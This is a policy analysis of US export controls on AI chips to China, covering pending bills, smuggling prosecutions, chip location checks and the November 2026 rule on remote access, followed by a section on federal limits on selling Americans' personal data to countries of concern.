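Nvidia's revenue from China was about $17 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2025, 13 per cent of its total. When the government restricted sales of the H20 chip that April, the company took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for stock and orders it could no longer use. Such figures overstate the loss to the American economy when chips are scarce, because Nvidia can use the same factory capacity to make chips for other customers. This doesn't apply to stock designed for China, and it would stop being true if demand elsewhere fell.

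*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani et al., Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 2024) studied American companies whose Chinese customers became subject to export controls. These suppliers lost a total of about $130 billion in stock-market value, and their profits, employment and bank borrowing fell. The study found no sign that they made up for the loss by moving their business to the United States or friendly countries. It covers controls on many kinds of technology, mostly from before the AI boom, so it is better evidence that export controls hurt suppliers than of how much today's chip rules cost.

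Toolmakers may have more to lose than Nvidia because China is a bigger part of their business. ASML expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China, according to Faisal. American toolmakers also use their profits to develop their next generation of machines. A ban that Japan and the Netherlands did not join would reduce those profits, and foreign competitors could take over the Chinese orders.

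China can also retaliate by restricting exports of materials. In 2023 it began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and military electronics. It banned their export to the United States in December 2024, one day after Washington tightened its controls on chipmaking tools and memory chips.

Rare earths give China more leverage. It refines about 90 per cent of these metals, which are used in magnets for cars, missiles and industrial motors. When it began to require licences for seven of them in April 2025, carmakers ran short within weeks, and Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week in May. The licensing was mainly a response to new tariffs. In October, ten days after BIS issued its rule on majority-owned affiliates of listed firms, China announced much wider restrictions. The trade truce that followed suspended the October restrictions and the BIS rule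 for a year, so China had used rare earths to win relief from an American export control.

The largest long-term drawback of export controls may be faster Chinese self-reliance. Chan argues that controls slow Chinese AI now but may speed up China's chip industry over the medium and long term. He says the first Trump administration's restrictions on Huawei and lithography, and the Biden administration's chip rules of 2022 and 2023, turned self-sufficiency into an urgent national priority for China. Chinese factories now aim to increase their output of advanced chips fivefold within one to two years.

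But Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before these controls. In 2014 it set a goal of leading every major part of the industry by 2030. The controls gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy domestic chips, but they also denied Chinese factories the machines needed to make good ones. Controls on chips alone would give Huawei a protected market without limiting its production, so they make more sense alongside controls on tools.

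### Three bills in Congress

According to Techkoll, the negotiated defence bill for fiscal year 2027, which the Senate Armed Services Committee released on 8 December 2026, includes the AI OVERWATCH Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act, which covers tracking chips after export. None of the three was law as of 9 December, when the text was due to go to the House Rules Committee before final votes in both chambers. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the controls within days, with bipartisan support.

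According to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), his bill as it stood in July would prohibit sales of the most advanced chips to China and other countries of concern for 18 months. For less advanced chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that a sale would not reduce American supply or give unauthorised users remote access. The bill would also end blanket approvals. Faisal adds that Congress would have 30 days to block such a licence.

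The AI OVERWATCH Act would mostly turn current chip policy into law. BIS already refuses to license Blackwell chips for China, and H200 sales could continue case by case. The main change is that the president could not lift the ban on the best chips as part of a trade deal. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were worried about such a deal in September, when they pressed Trump over his dealings with Xi Jinping as the two leaders met. The protection would be temporary, and blocking an individual licence would presumably require a resolution that the president could veto.

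The previous year's defence bill had included a similar measure, Banks' GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority in buying advanced chips. Nvidia, with White House support, got it removed. Banks' office says the January H200 rule adopted the act's main principles.

The SCALE Act, which is outside the three-bill package but also has the House China committee's support, would tie the limit on exports to what China can make for itself at scale. If Chinese factories could mass-produce chips with a TPP of 8,000, for example, American companies might be allowed to sell chips of about that level, but not the more powerful H200. This would answer the main objection to selling older chips, because the sales would compete with Chinese products without giving China anything much better. But it would be difficult for American officials to judge how many working chips China's secretive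 industry makes, and both Nvidia and Huawei would have reasons to encourage a high estimate.

The MATCH Act would probably change more than the AI OVERWATCH Act. It would apply controls on the most important chipmaking tools to all of China, not just to particular factories. The US government would first ask allies to adopt matching restrictions within 150 days. If they did not, it could act alone by claiming authority over foreign machines that contain American parts or rely on American technology. Negotiators softened an earlier ban on servicing restricted tools in China, according to Faisal, who described the terms four days before the final text appeared. Companies such as ASML would instead need American permission.

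Beijing has denounced the bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, July 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The Netherlands and Japan may object too, because the law would let Washington decide which machines their companies could sell. But both have cooperated with some tool controls before, and joint restrictions would stop their companies from losing orders to each other. It would be riskier for Washington to act alone, because ASML and Tokyo Electron would have a strong reason to replace American parts in the machines they sell to China.

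## Stopping chip smuggling and the remote use of chips abroad

A ban on selling Nvidia's best chips to China achieves little if buyers in other countries can pass them on. Chinese companies have got round the controls by smuggling chips into China and by renting them in data centres abroad. Smuggling is a crime, but renting was generally lawful until November 2026.

### The Super Micro case

In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three people with diverting AI servers to China on an enormous scale. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds the servers. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang worked in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged scheme:

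1. Liaw and Chang had a company in Southeast Asia order servers as if for its own use.
2. The manufacturer shipped the servers, many of them assembled in the United States, to Taiwan and then to the buyer elsewhere in Southeast Asia.
3. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China.
4. The defendants and the buyer's executives gave the manufacturer false documents that named the buyer as the final user.
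5. Before inspections, they filled warehouses with thousands of "dummy" servers, replicas that did not work.

The manufacturer's auditors visited one of these warehouses in August 2025. Before a later Commerce Department visit, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas, and a surveillance camera recorded them.

The Southeast Asian company spent $2.5 billion on servers in 2024 and 2025, and news reports usually give that figure as the size of the smuggling case. Prosecutors have quantified the diversion only for late April to mid-May 2025, when they say at least $510 million worth of servers went to China.

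Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea does not establish the others' guilt. Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026), and Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Super Micro is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three men. Prosecutors say the defendants deceived the company's compliance team.

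The case expanded on 8 December to include a new defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao. The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that the group diverted servers partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. Megaspeed is a large buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

Smaller cases follow a similar pattern. The House Select Committee on the CCP lists a California front company that allegedly sent at least 21 shipments through Singapore and Malaysia, and a Tampa property firm that allegedly shipped through Malaysia and Thailand. Another case, which prosecutors called Operation Gatekeeper, involved at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. Warehouse workers relabelled the chips with an invented brand name, "SANDKYAN", and declared them as adapters. One defendant has pleaded guilty.

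### How many chips get through

Nobody has a reliable count of the AI chips smuggled into China. In June 2025 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in during 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the researchers had to rely on indirect evidence, and the estimate predates most of the big prosecutions. Smuggling on the scale of the central estimate would matter a great deal, since it equals 70 per cent of the 200,000 advanced chips that American officials thought Huawei could make in 2025.

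The court cases allow a rough cross-check. In another case from March 2026, the defendants allegedly tried to order 750 servers for $170 million, or about $227,000 each. ByteDance's arrangement in Malaysia cost more than $2.5 billion for about 36,000 newer chips, or roughly $555,000 for every eight. If a server holds eight chips, $510 million would buy between about 7,000 and 18,000 chips at those prices, and the full $2.5 billion would buy between 36,000 and 88,000.

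One network may therefore have moved at least 7,000 chips in about three weeks, which makes the bottom of the CNAS range look too low for 2025. But prosecutors chose to highlight those weeks, which may have been exceptional. Court cases also leave out schemes that nobody has caught.

Some of the chips may have reached leading laboratories. The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on "several thousand" banned Blackwell chips. A senior Trump administration official later told Reuters that DeepSeek had such chips, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, and would probably remove the technical signs that it had used them.

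### Checking where a chip is

A chip can help show where it is. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures how long the exchange took. The signature shows which chip replied, and the random number prevents anyone from preparing the answer in advance.

A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If a chip replies to a server's message within 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled for at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server. Busy networks, indirect cables, the chip's own processing and deliberate delays by a smuggler all add time, which makes the chip look further away than it is. A smuggler cannot make the signal travel faster, so a chip in Shanghai can't pass for one in Singapore just by relaying its messages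 through a computer there.

How useful this is depends on the distance to China. Hainan island, the nearest large piece of Chinese territory to Singapore, is more than 1,900 km away, so a reply to a Singapore server within 19 milliseconds would normally rule out China. The southern edge of Yunnan province is only a little over 800 km from Bangkok, so the limit for a server there would be 8 milliseconds. Radio signals and lasers in open air travel 50% faster than light in fibre, so someone with a chain of radio towers or satellites could reply from China within these limits. A cautious examiner would use 13 milliseconds in Singapore and about 5 in Bangkok.

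The check can also be fooled if someone extracts a chip's secret key, because a computer in Singapore can then respond in place of a chip in China. A chip that is switched off does not respond, and in the Super Micro case, replicas stood in for servers that were supposedly in storage. A tracking rule would therefore have to treat a long silence as a warning sign. Most servers should not be in storage for months anyway, because they lose value quickly.

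Location checks also don't stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad. A check on a chip in Malaysia will correctly show that it is in Malaysia, even if a Chinese company is using it remotely all day.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they received credible information that someone had diverted a chip or tampered with its security. By April 2026 the House Select Committee on the CCP was describing a more flexible bill, under which Commerce could require any technical measure that reliably detects diversion. The act is part of the negotiated defence bill, which was not yet law on 9 December.

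A flexible law makes sense, because one that specified a timing check would become useless if smugglers learned to extract keys. But flexibility also leaves the hardest decisions to BIS. A software check could use keys that recent chips already contain, and Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional software of this kind by December 2025. Tamper-resistant hardware would be more secure but would take years to reach customers.

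Nvidia has argued that built-in tracking or remote shut-off would create flaws for hackers to exploit. In August 2025 it compared such proposals to the Clipper chip, a failed American plan of the 1990s to give the government a way into encrypted phone calls. The comparison is fair for a remote off-switch but less so for a location check, which needs neither access to a customer's data nor the power to stop the chip. Still, any added function gives attackers something else to probe. Location checks also conflict with the strictest security for model weights, because a facility cut off from the internet can't answer an outside server. BIS could allow such a facility to use a trusted server on site, or accept physical inspections instead.

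Foreign customers may worry more about what Washington might add to the system later than about its first version. Allied governments saw the Commerce Department shut down an Anthropic model in June 2026, so they have some reason to be nervous about chips that report to an American authority. A narrow law that banned remote shut-off and limited who could see the location data would address part of this concern.

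Suspicion of American chips is already strong in China. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Tracking would give Beijing another reason to discourage lawful purchases, which matters to people who want China to depend on American chips. The objection is weak as an argument about enforcement, because smuggling would fall if tracking deterred smugglers from buying the chips.

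### Renting chips in other countries

A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia can send its data and code over the internet, train a model there and send the finished weights back to China. The committee cites a report that Alibaba trained its latest Qwen models in Southeast Asian data centres to get access to Nvidia chips. ByteDance reportedly used Aolani Cloud, a company whose hardware was worth about $100 million before a build-out of roughly $2.5 billion.

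This was possible because BIS regulated where a chip went but not who used it remotely. BIS advised in 2009 and 2014 that remote use is not an export, and that advice also covered rented computing power, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

Since November 2023, BIS has required a licence to send advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, including their foreign subsidiaries. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era system of worldwide chip licensing, which left exporters unsure whether the older requirement still applied. Quartz (2026) reported on the resulting question of whether Chinese companies had obtained Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia without the necessary licences. On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance confirming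 that the requirement had remained in force, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

### The November 2026 rule

BIS released its rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports an advanced chip, or passes one on abroad, now needs a licence if they know that it will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot avoid the rule by not asking.

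"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the government's measure of chip power. That is about 333 of Nvidia's B200 chips or 758 of its H200s. ByteDance's reported 36,000 B200s would be 108 times the limit. BIS counts data centres together if they are networked to work as one, so a company can't avoid the limit by splitting a cluster between neighbouring buildings.

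A cluster of 333 B200s, just under the threshold, could train a model like DeepSeek's V3 in a little over four months. Running at 40 per cent of their top speed, the chips would perform about 2.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 90 days. V3 used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so by the usual rule of thumb its training took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. However, V3 came out in December 2024, and the same cluster would need more than ten years to perform the 10<sup>26</sup> operations that the FRONTIER Act uses to define a frontier model.

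Several provisions affect chips that are already abroad:

- A licence is also necessary if a data centre later changes its use, for example by renting to a Chinese customer chips that it had bought for someone else.
- Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to such companies have 90 days to get a licence, until 17 February 2027. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions".
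- The rule covers American chips even after someone has built them into a foreign product, however small their share of its value.

The threat of future restrictions is probably BIS's best leverage over existing data centres, because a cloud company must keep buying new chips to stay competitive. The threat is much less effective against an operator that already has all the chips it needs.

BIS also added a general licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick found a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion in those countries (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The smuggling cases support that judgement for at least Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt, but the exporter must report the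 transactions. An American cloud provider can therefore build in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one.

The rule gives some relief to qualifying shipments already on their way and makes an exception for a "commercial recommender", presumably software that chooses which videos or products to show people. The exception could be important to ByteDance, whose apps depend on recommendations. It would also give customers a reason to describe their work as recommendation, which a data centre might find hard to check.

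The same rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the export classification for AI model weights. BIS had not been enforcing that classification.

Morrison Foerster warns that BIS also made "contestable assertions" about whether past rentals to Chinese companies were legal. A data-centre operator that relied on the 2009 and 2014 advice would have a strong complaint if BIS now punished it for doing so. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the threshold.

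### The Nvidia scandal

Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026) called the rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026), Huang resigned on 12 November, four days before BIS released the rule, and the finance chief, Colette Kress, took over temporarily. AsiaOne's *Jensen Huang built the company that powers AI* (2026) says his departure followed reports of extramarital affairs and of ties to an alleged Chinese spy.

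According to Johnson, a business associate of Huang's at Megaspeed reportedly helped broker $12 billion in chip deals between the two companies, and some of the chips may have gone to China. US policymakers are looking at whether she is a Chinese government asset. These allegations are unproven, and Huang is not one of the three defendants in the December indictment.

The scandal may have affected the timing of the rule, but the idea is older. The House committee had called for similar limits in April, and Wiley described the rule as "long-awaited". BIS (2026) said in its announcement that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule, which is odd for an export rule and may mean that the White House wanted closer control.

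### The Remote Access Security Act

The November rule controls chips that leave the United States, so it does not appear to stop a Chinese company from renting chips in an American data centre. The House committee recommended addressing that gap with separate restrictions on cloud providers in the United States.

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS restrict remote access in the same way as exports. BIS could then regulate chip rentals wherever the chips were, and would have a stronger legal position if anyone cited its earlier advice against it in court. The House passed the bill 369 to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. It was still pending in June 2026 and is not one of the three export-control bills in the negotiated defence text of 8 December.

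A broad power of this kind could be misused, for example to support another order like the one against Anthropic in June. Congress could limit it to large amounts of computing, which would cover training big models but leave ordinary cloud customers alone.

### What the rental limits may achieve

Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to these chips, according to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times. That would be a large effect for a single rule, but cutting off all access would be hard, and a company may exaggerate the harm of a rule it hopes to soften.

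Moonshot could get part of the computing power elsewhere. It could rent several small clusters below the threshold from unconnected providers, although it would need about 108 to replace a site like ByteDance's, and training one model across them would be slow and awkward. It could also use Chinese chips or buy smuggled ones. A Chinese founder might move a company's headquarters to Singapore, which would take it outside the definition if the move was genuine and no Chinese parent remained.

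Closing the rental market will probably make smuggling more profitable, because a company that could legally rent B200s in Malaysia had little reason to pay a smuggler's premium. The rule still has some value, since smuggled chips are more expensive, harder to repair and harder to assemble into a large cluster, but it will need more enforcement than its drafters may have planned for.

### Subsidiaries of listed companies

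Until September 2025, a company on the Entity List could often keep buying controlled goods through a subsidiary that BIS had not listed by name. BIS then extended the restrictions to majority-owned affiliates, but it suspended that rule from 10 November 2025 under the trade truce with China. According to BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), the suspension was to end on 9 November 2026 unless BIS extended it, so exporters need to check for a later notice to know which rule applies.

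The STOP Shells Act would put the rule into law. Its main benefit would be that an administration could no longer suspend the rule by itself as part of a trade deal, but the United States would also lose a source of leverage in disputes such as the one over rare earths.

Exporters would have to find out who owns each customer, which is difficult where ownership records are secret or out of date. A listed company could reduce its stake to 49 per cent, or have someone else hold the shares for it. Most of the front companies in the smuggling cases were not open subsidiaries of any company, so the act would do little against them.

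### Penalties

Violating export controls is punishable by up to 20 years in prison. The maximum civil fine is the greater of about $375,000 and twice the value of the transaction. The House committee considers these limits too low and thinks some exporters treat penalties as a cost of doing business.

Suppose a distributor makes a 10 per cent profit on servers that it suspects will go to China. A fine of twice the servers' value would wipe out the expected profit if the chance of getting caught were above 5 per cent. For a smuggler with a 50 per cent mark-up, the chance would have to be above 25 per cent. Doubling the fine would halve both thresholds, provided the company could pay, and Congress has no other way to achieve this at such a low cost.

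Higher fines would do most to make manufacturers and distributors check their customers, because large companies do pay them. Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university. Higher fines would not deter a shell company with an empty bank account, and a broker in China or Taiwan may never face an American judge. The committee also wants chief executives to certify some high-risk licence applications personally, which would make it harder for them to claim ignorance.

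### Inspectors or tracking

BIS has a small budget for an agency with worldwide duties. It received $191 million in fiscal year 2024 and about $235 million in 2026. In 2025 it had around a dozen export control officers abroad, one of whom covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

Adding 40 officers abroad would more than quadruple the number there. If each cost $1 million a year, including travel, translation and support, the total would be $40 million a year. That is about a sixth of the BIS budget and less than a tenth of the value of the servers allegedly diverted in a few weeks of 2025, which was $510 million.

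More visits would help only if the officers ran better tests. The dummy servers had the right stickers and boxes, but they did not work, so an officer who plugged in a few at random would have exposed the fraud. Even if half the servers in a warehouse were real, a random sample of ten would include at least one dummy about 99.9 percent of the time.

The direct cost of location checks may be modest if they use existing keys and software, but the indirect cost is harder to predict. If American companies had $100 billion in foreign orders and lost 1 per cent of them because customers distrusted tracking, the $1 billion in lost sales would be 25 times the annual cost of the 40 officers. If customers accepted the checks as they accept other security software, tracking could be the cheaper option per chip covered.

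Tracking covers every connected chip all the time, which no team of inspectors could do, but it would also produce false alarms. If exporters shipped a million chips and 1 per cent failed to respond in a given week because of repairs or network faults, BIS would have 10,000 alerts. It would have to look for patterns, such as hundreds of servers from one order that stopped responding after delivery, and then send someone to the warehouse. Hiring more inspectors is therefore the better first step, because they are useful even without tracking, and BIS could do little with a tracking system except list missing chips if it had too few of them.

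Paying informants may be cheaper than either. The alleged Super Micro scheme involved company executives, brokers, a logistics firm and whoever supplied thousands of fake servers, which means many people could have reported it. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a Senate bill from 2025, would pay whistleblowers a share of the fines their information helped collect.

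## Limits on the sale and transfer of Americans' data

A data broker can send Americans' personal records to a buyer in China in minutes, whereas smugglers have to move chips physically across a border. Such sales of data were generally legal until 2024.

### How bought data becomes intelligence

A phone's location often reaches a data broker through an ordinary app. The app may contain another company's code that reports the phone's position, or it may sell advertising space in automated auctions that send details about the phone to potential bidders. A typical record has a place, a time and an advertising identifier, a code that identifies the phone but doesn't name its owner.

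An analyst can fairly easily use a phone's location data to find its owner's name. The phone is probably at the owner's home at night and workplace on weekdays, and the analyst can look up the home address in property records or another broker's file. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye et al., 2013) found that four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95 per cent of people among 1.5 million phone users. According to Licata's *Closing the Front Door* (2026), New York Times reporters in 2019 used a file of more than 50 billion supposedly anonymous location points to follow a Secret Service agent, and worked out the president's movements from the agent's. Once an analyst has a name, financial records may show that the person is in debt, and health records may show something the person would rather hide.

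In 2023, researchers at Duke University tested how easily a foreign government could buy such records. Posing as international buyers, they paid American brokers 12 to 32 cents per record for data on nearly 30,000 service members and 5,000 of their friends and relatives. The data covered home addresses, health conditions, finances and religion, and the researchers could select people living near Fort Bragg or Quantico. The purchases were legal. At those prices, one record on each of the roughly 1.3 million Americans on active duty would cost between $156,000 and $416,000.

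In November 2024 WIRED and two German news organisations reported that they had used a free sample from a Florida data broker, containing 3.6 billion location points from phones in Germany, to track people who worked at American bases there. In April 2026 US Central Command confirmed that it had received several reports of adversaries using commercial location data to target or watch American personnel in the Persian Gulf. Licata calls this the first such official confirmation from an active war zone. But threat reports do not prove that purchased data guided an attack, and the adversary was presumably Iran. There appears to be no public case in which China used data from an American broker against a particular person.

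### What AI adds

The Justice Department says that hostile countries use AI to exploit personal data more effectively, but its fact sheet gives no example. The Duke researchers and the Times reporters showed the danger without using AI. The best-known account of China exploiting personal data on a large scale involves stolen rather than purchased data. Former American officials told Foreign Policy in 2020 that from about 2013 Chinese intelligence had been identifying undercover CIA officers soon after they arrived in Africa and Europe. The officials, who spoke anonymously, suspected that hacked data had helped. The events they described took place long before today's AI models existed.

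AI would probably help mainly by reducing the labour involved. Staab and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, had language models guess personal details, such as income and home city, from people's Reddit comments. The best model's first guess was right about 85 per cent of the time, and it worked about 240 times as fast as human investigators. If an analyst needs an hour to profile one service member, profiling 30,000 would take about 15 years of full-time work, or 125 hours at 240 times the speed. The experiment tested guesses from writing, not the matching of location files, so this is only an indication of what may be possible.

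Nobody has publicly documented China using purchased American data to choose targets automatically, though the fear is reasonable. Spies also have simpler ways to find targets. In June 2026 the United States seized the websites of consulting firms allegedly linked to China that offered paid research work to people with national-security expertise (DiMolfetta, 2026, *DOJ shutters alleged China-linked operation targeting current and former feds*). People who answer such offers identify themselves, so the recruiter doesn't need to buy data about them.

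### The Data Security Program

The main federal limit is the Justice Department's Data Security Program. President Biden ordered it in February 2024 under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and the department issued the final rule, *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), in the last weeks of his term. The rule took effect on 8 April 2025 under President Trump. The department said it would not prioritize civil enforcement until 8 July (Edwards, *DOJ Takes Steps to Implement Data Security Program*, 2025), and audit duties began in October.

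The rule limits deals with six "countries of concern": China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. It also limits deals with "covered persons", which include companies based in those countries, foreigners who mainly live there, and foreigners who work for their governments or for covered companies. A Chinese citizen living in the United States is not covered unless the Attorney General names that person individually.

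A foreign company is also covered if countries of concern or covered persons own 50 per cent or more of it. This test follows chains of ownership. *Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), in the government's online collection of regulations (eCFR), gives an example in which a resident of China owns half of company A. Company A wholly owns companies B and C, which together own half of company D. Company D is covered, even though the Chinese resident's effective share of it is only a quarter.

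The rule bans selling or licensing data to covered persons who did not collect it from the people concerned, which it calls data brokerage. It also bans commercial deals that give covered persons bulk genetic and similar biological data. Other contracts with suppliers or employees, and investments that are more than passive, are legal if the American company follows federal security requirements, such as encryption and access limits. A hospital could therefore hire a Chinese firm to maintain its computers only if it kept the firm from reading patients' records.

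Most of the rule applies only above a minimum volume, counted over 12 months:

| Type of data | The rule applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Other large-scale biological data, such as proteins | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face scans and voice prints | 1,000 people |
| Location to within 1,000 metres | 1,000 devices |
| Health records | 10,000 people |
| Financial records | 10,000 people |
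| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a Social Security number | 100,000 people |
| A mixture of these | The lowest limit for any type in the set |

The rule covers government-related data in any quantity. This includes precise location data from any area on an official list of sensitive sites, and any sensitive data that the seller markets as being about current or recent government staff, including soldiers. The Duke files would qualify because the brokers advertised them as military. A broker that sold a small file without mentioning that it included soldiers' data might still comply with the rule.

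Some of the official examples involve AI. An American self-driving car company may not sell bulk location data to its Chinese parent to help develop AI. Selling access to a chatbot can also count as transferring the data it was trained on. An American company may not sell a covered person a subscription to a chatbot trained on Americans' health records if the company knows, or should know, that the chatbot can be prompted to reproduce them.

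### A sale of location data from 5,000 phones

Suppose an American broker wants to sell a month of precise location data from 5,000 American phones to a firm in Singapore that is half owned by a company in Beijing.

The sale is illegal because 5,000 phones is above the limit of 1,000 and the half share makes the firm a covered person. It would still be illegal if the seller removed identifiers or encrypted the file. Ten sales covering 500 phones each would also be illegal if one seller made them to the same buyer within 12 months, because the rule adds them together.

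Small changes to the facts can make the sale legal under this rule:

- If the Beijing company owned 49 per cent and the other owners had no ties to countries of concern, the broker could sell the data under a contract that banned resale to them.
- If the firm was organised only under American law, the rule would treat it as American despite its half-Chinese ownership. The broker could sell it the data, but the firm could not then sell the data to its Chinese owner.
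- If the file covered only 800 phones, it would be below the minimum, unless some of the locations were on the official list or the broker marketed the phones as belonging to government staff.

When the department issued the rule, the maximum civil fine was the greater of $368,136 or twice the value of the deal. At 12 cents each, 5,000 records would sell for $600, so a broker would have to be very confident of escaping detection to make the sale worthwhile. A deliberate violation can also lead to 20 years in prison.

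### The 2024 Act

Congress passed the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act in April 2024, and it took effect that June. The Act is simpler than the Justice Department's rule and in some ways stricter:

| | Data Security Program | 2024 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Venezuela | China, Iran, North Korea, Russia |
| Sellers covered | Any American person or company | Brokers that did not collect the data directly from the people concerned |
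| Foreign stake that makes a buyer off limits | 50% | 20% |
| Buyers registered in the United States | Allowed unless the Attorney General names them | Off limits if they meet the ownership test |
| Minimum volume | Yes, except for government-related data | None |
| Enforced by | Justice Department | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) |
| Maximum civil fine | $368,136 or twice the value of the deal | $53,088 per violation |

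The Act also covers more kinds of information, including private messages, membership of the armed forces and data about people under 17, according to a warning letter from the FTC (2026).

The Act would still forbid the sale in all three variations of the phone example, as long as the broker had bought the data from someone else. If a court counted each phone as a separate violation, the maximum fine would be about $265 million.

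The Act does not apply to an app company that sells location data it collected from its own users. The Data Security Program covers such sales unless the buyer is registered only in the United States. An app company could therefore sell its users' locations to a Chinese-owned American firm without breaking either law, as long as it did not know the firm was a front for passing on the data.

### Enforcement so far

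In early 2025 the FTC signalled that enforcing PADFAA would be a priority, but Morrison Foerster's *FTC Looks to Leverage PADFAA Enforcement* noted in July that the agency had not yet publicly brought a case. On 9 February 2026 the FTC sent warning letters to 13 data brokers, some of which had offered information about people's military status. As of early December 2026, no FTC case under the Act was publicly known.

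The Justice Department has done even less in public. Licata, a former deputy head of the department's data security work, wrote on 12 August 2026 that the program had "largely remained inert" since the guidance of April 2025, and urged the department to bring its first civil cases. The newest guidance on the program's page, the Justice Department's *Data Security*, dates from September 2025.

Licata is obviously attached to the Data Security Program, which he helped to build, but the budget supports his account. The Justice Department's *FY 2027 Performance Budget* for its National Security Division details the division's work on foreign investment, telecommunications and apps, but does not list administering this program among those duties. It requests no new program funding. Licata cites a departmental estimate that running the program would cost about $15 million a year, or 12 per cent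 of the division's $123 million request. The division's counterintelligence and export-control section has also shrunk from 45 criminal prosecutors in mid-2024 to 27.

In March 2026 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, found 33 brokers that had told California they sold or shared data in 2025 with "foreign actors", which state law defines as governments or businesses tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The disclosures give investigators a list of companies to question, but they don't prove that the brokers broke federal law, since some data is exempt and some sales may have been too small for the Justice Department's rule to cover.

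Private lawyers have also started to use the rules. A proposed class action accuses Google of breaking the Justice Department's rule by sharing users' data with the Chinese shopping company Temu, according to Law360's *Google Data Sharing With Temu Violates DOJ Rule, Suit Says*. If courts accept such claims, the threat of lawsuits could partly make up for weak government enforcement, but judges would have to settle questions that the department could answer more cheaply through guidance.

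### Costs and objections

The Justice Department estimated that the rule would cost companies roughly half a billion dollars a year. That is more than 30 times what it would cost the government to run the program properly. Companies have to find out what data they hold, who can see it and who owns their customers. Those with restricted contracts must also have annual audits and keep records for ten years. If the department does not enforce the rule, careless companies can avoid these costs and keep selling data.

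Researchers object to the rule's effect on scientific collaboration. The limit of 100 genomes is low enough to cover a fairly small study, and universities have had to explain the rule to their staff, as CU Anschutz does in *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule*. The department replies that the rule restricts only commercial deals. An American scientist can share bulk genetic data with a Chinese co-author if no money or other benefit changes hands, but cannot accept a Chinese university's grant that requires sharing the data.

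That is a sensible way to protect research, but the data would be equally useful to Chinese intelligence in both cases. The exemption for federally funded work has the same problem. In one official example, a hospital with a federal grant may give a covered foreign laboratory bulk genetic data that it could not provide in a private project. The National Institutes of Health narrowed this gap in April 2025 by barring institutions in the six countries from its controlled-access databases.

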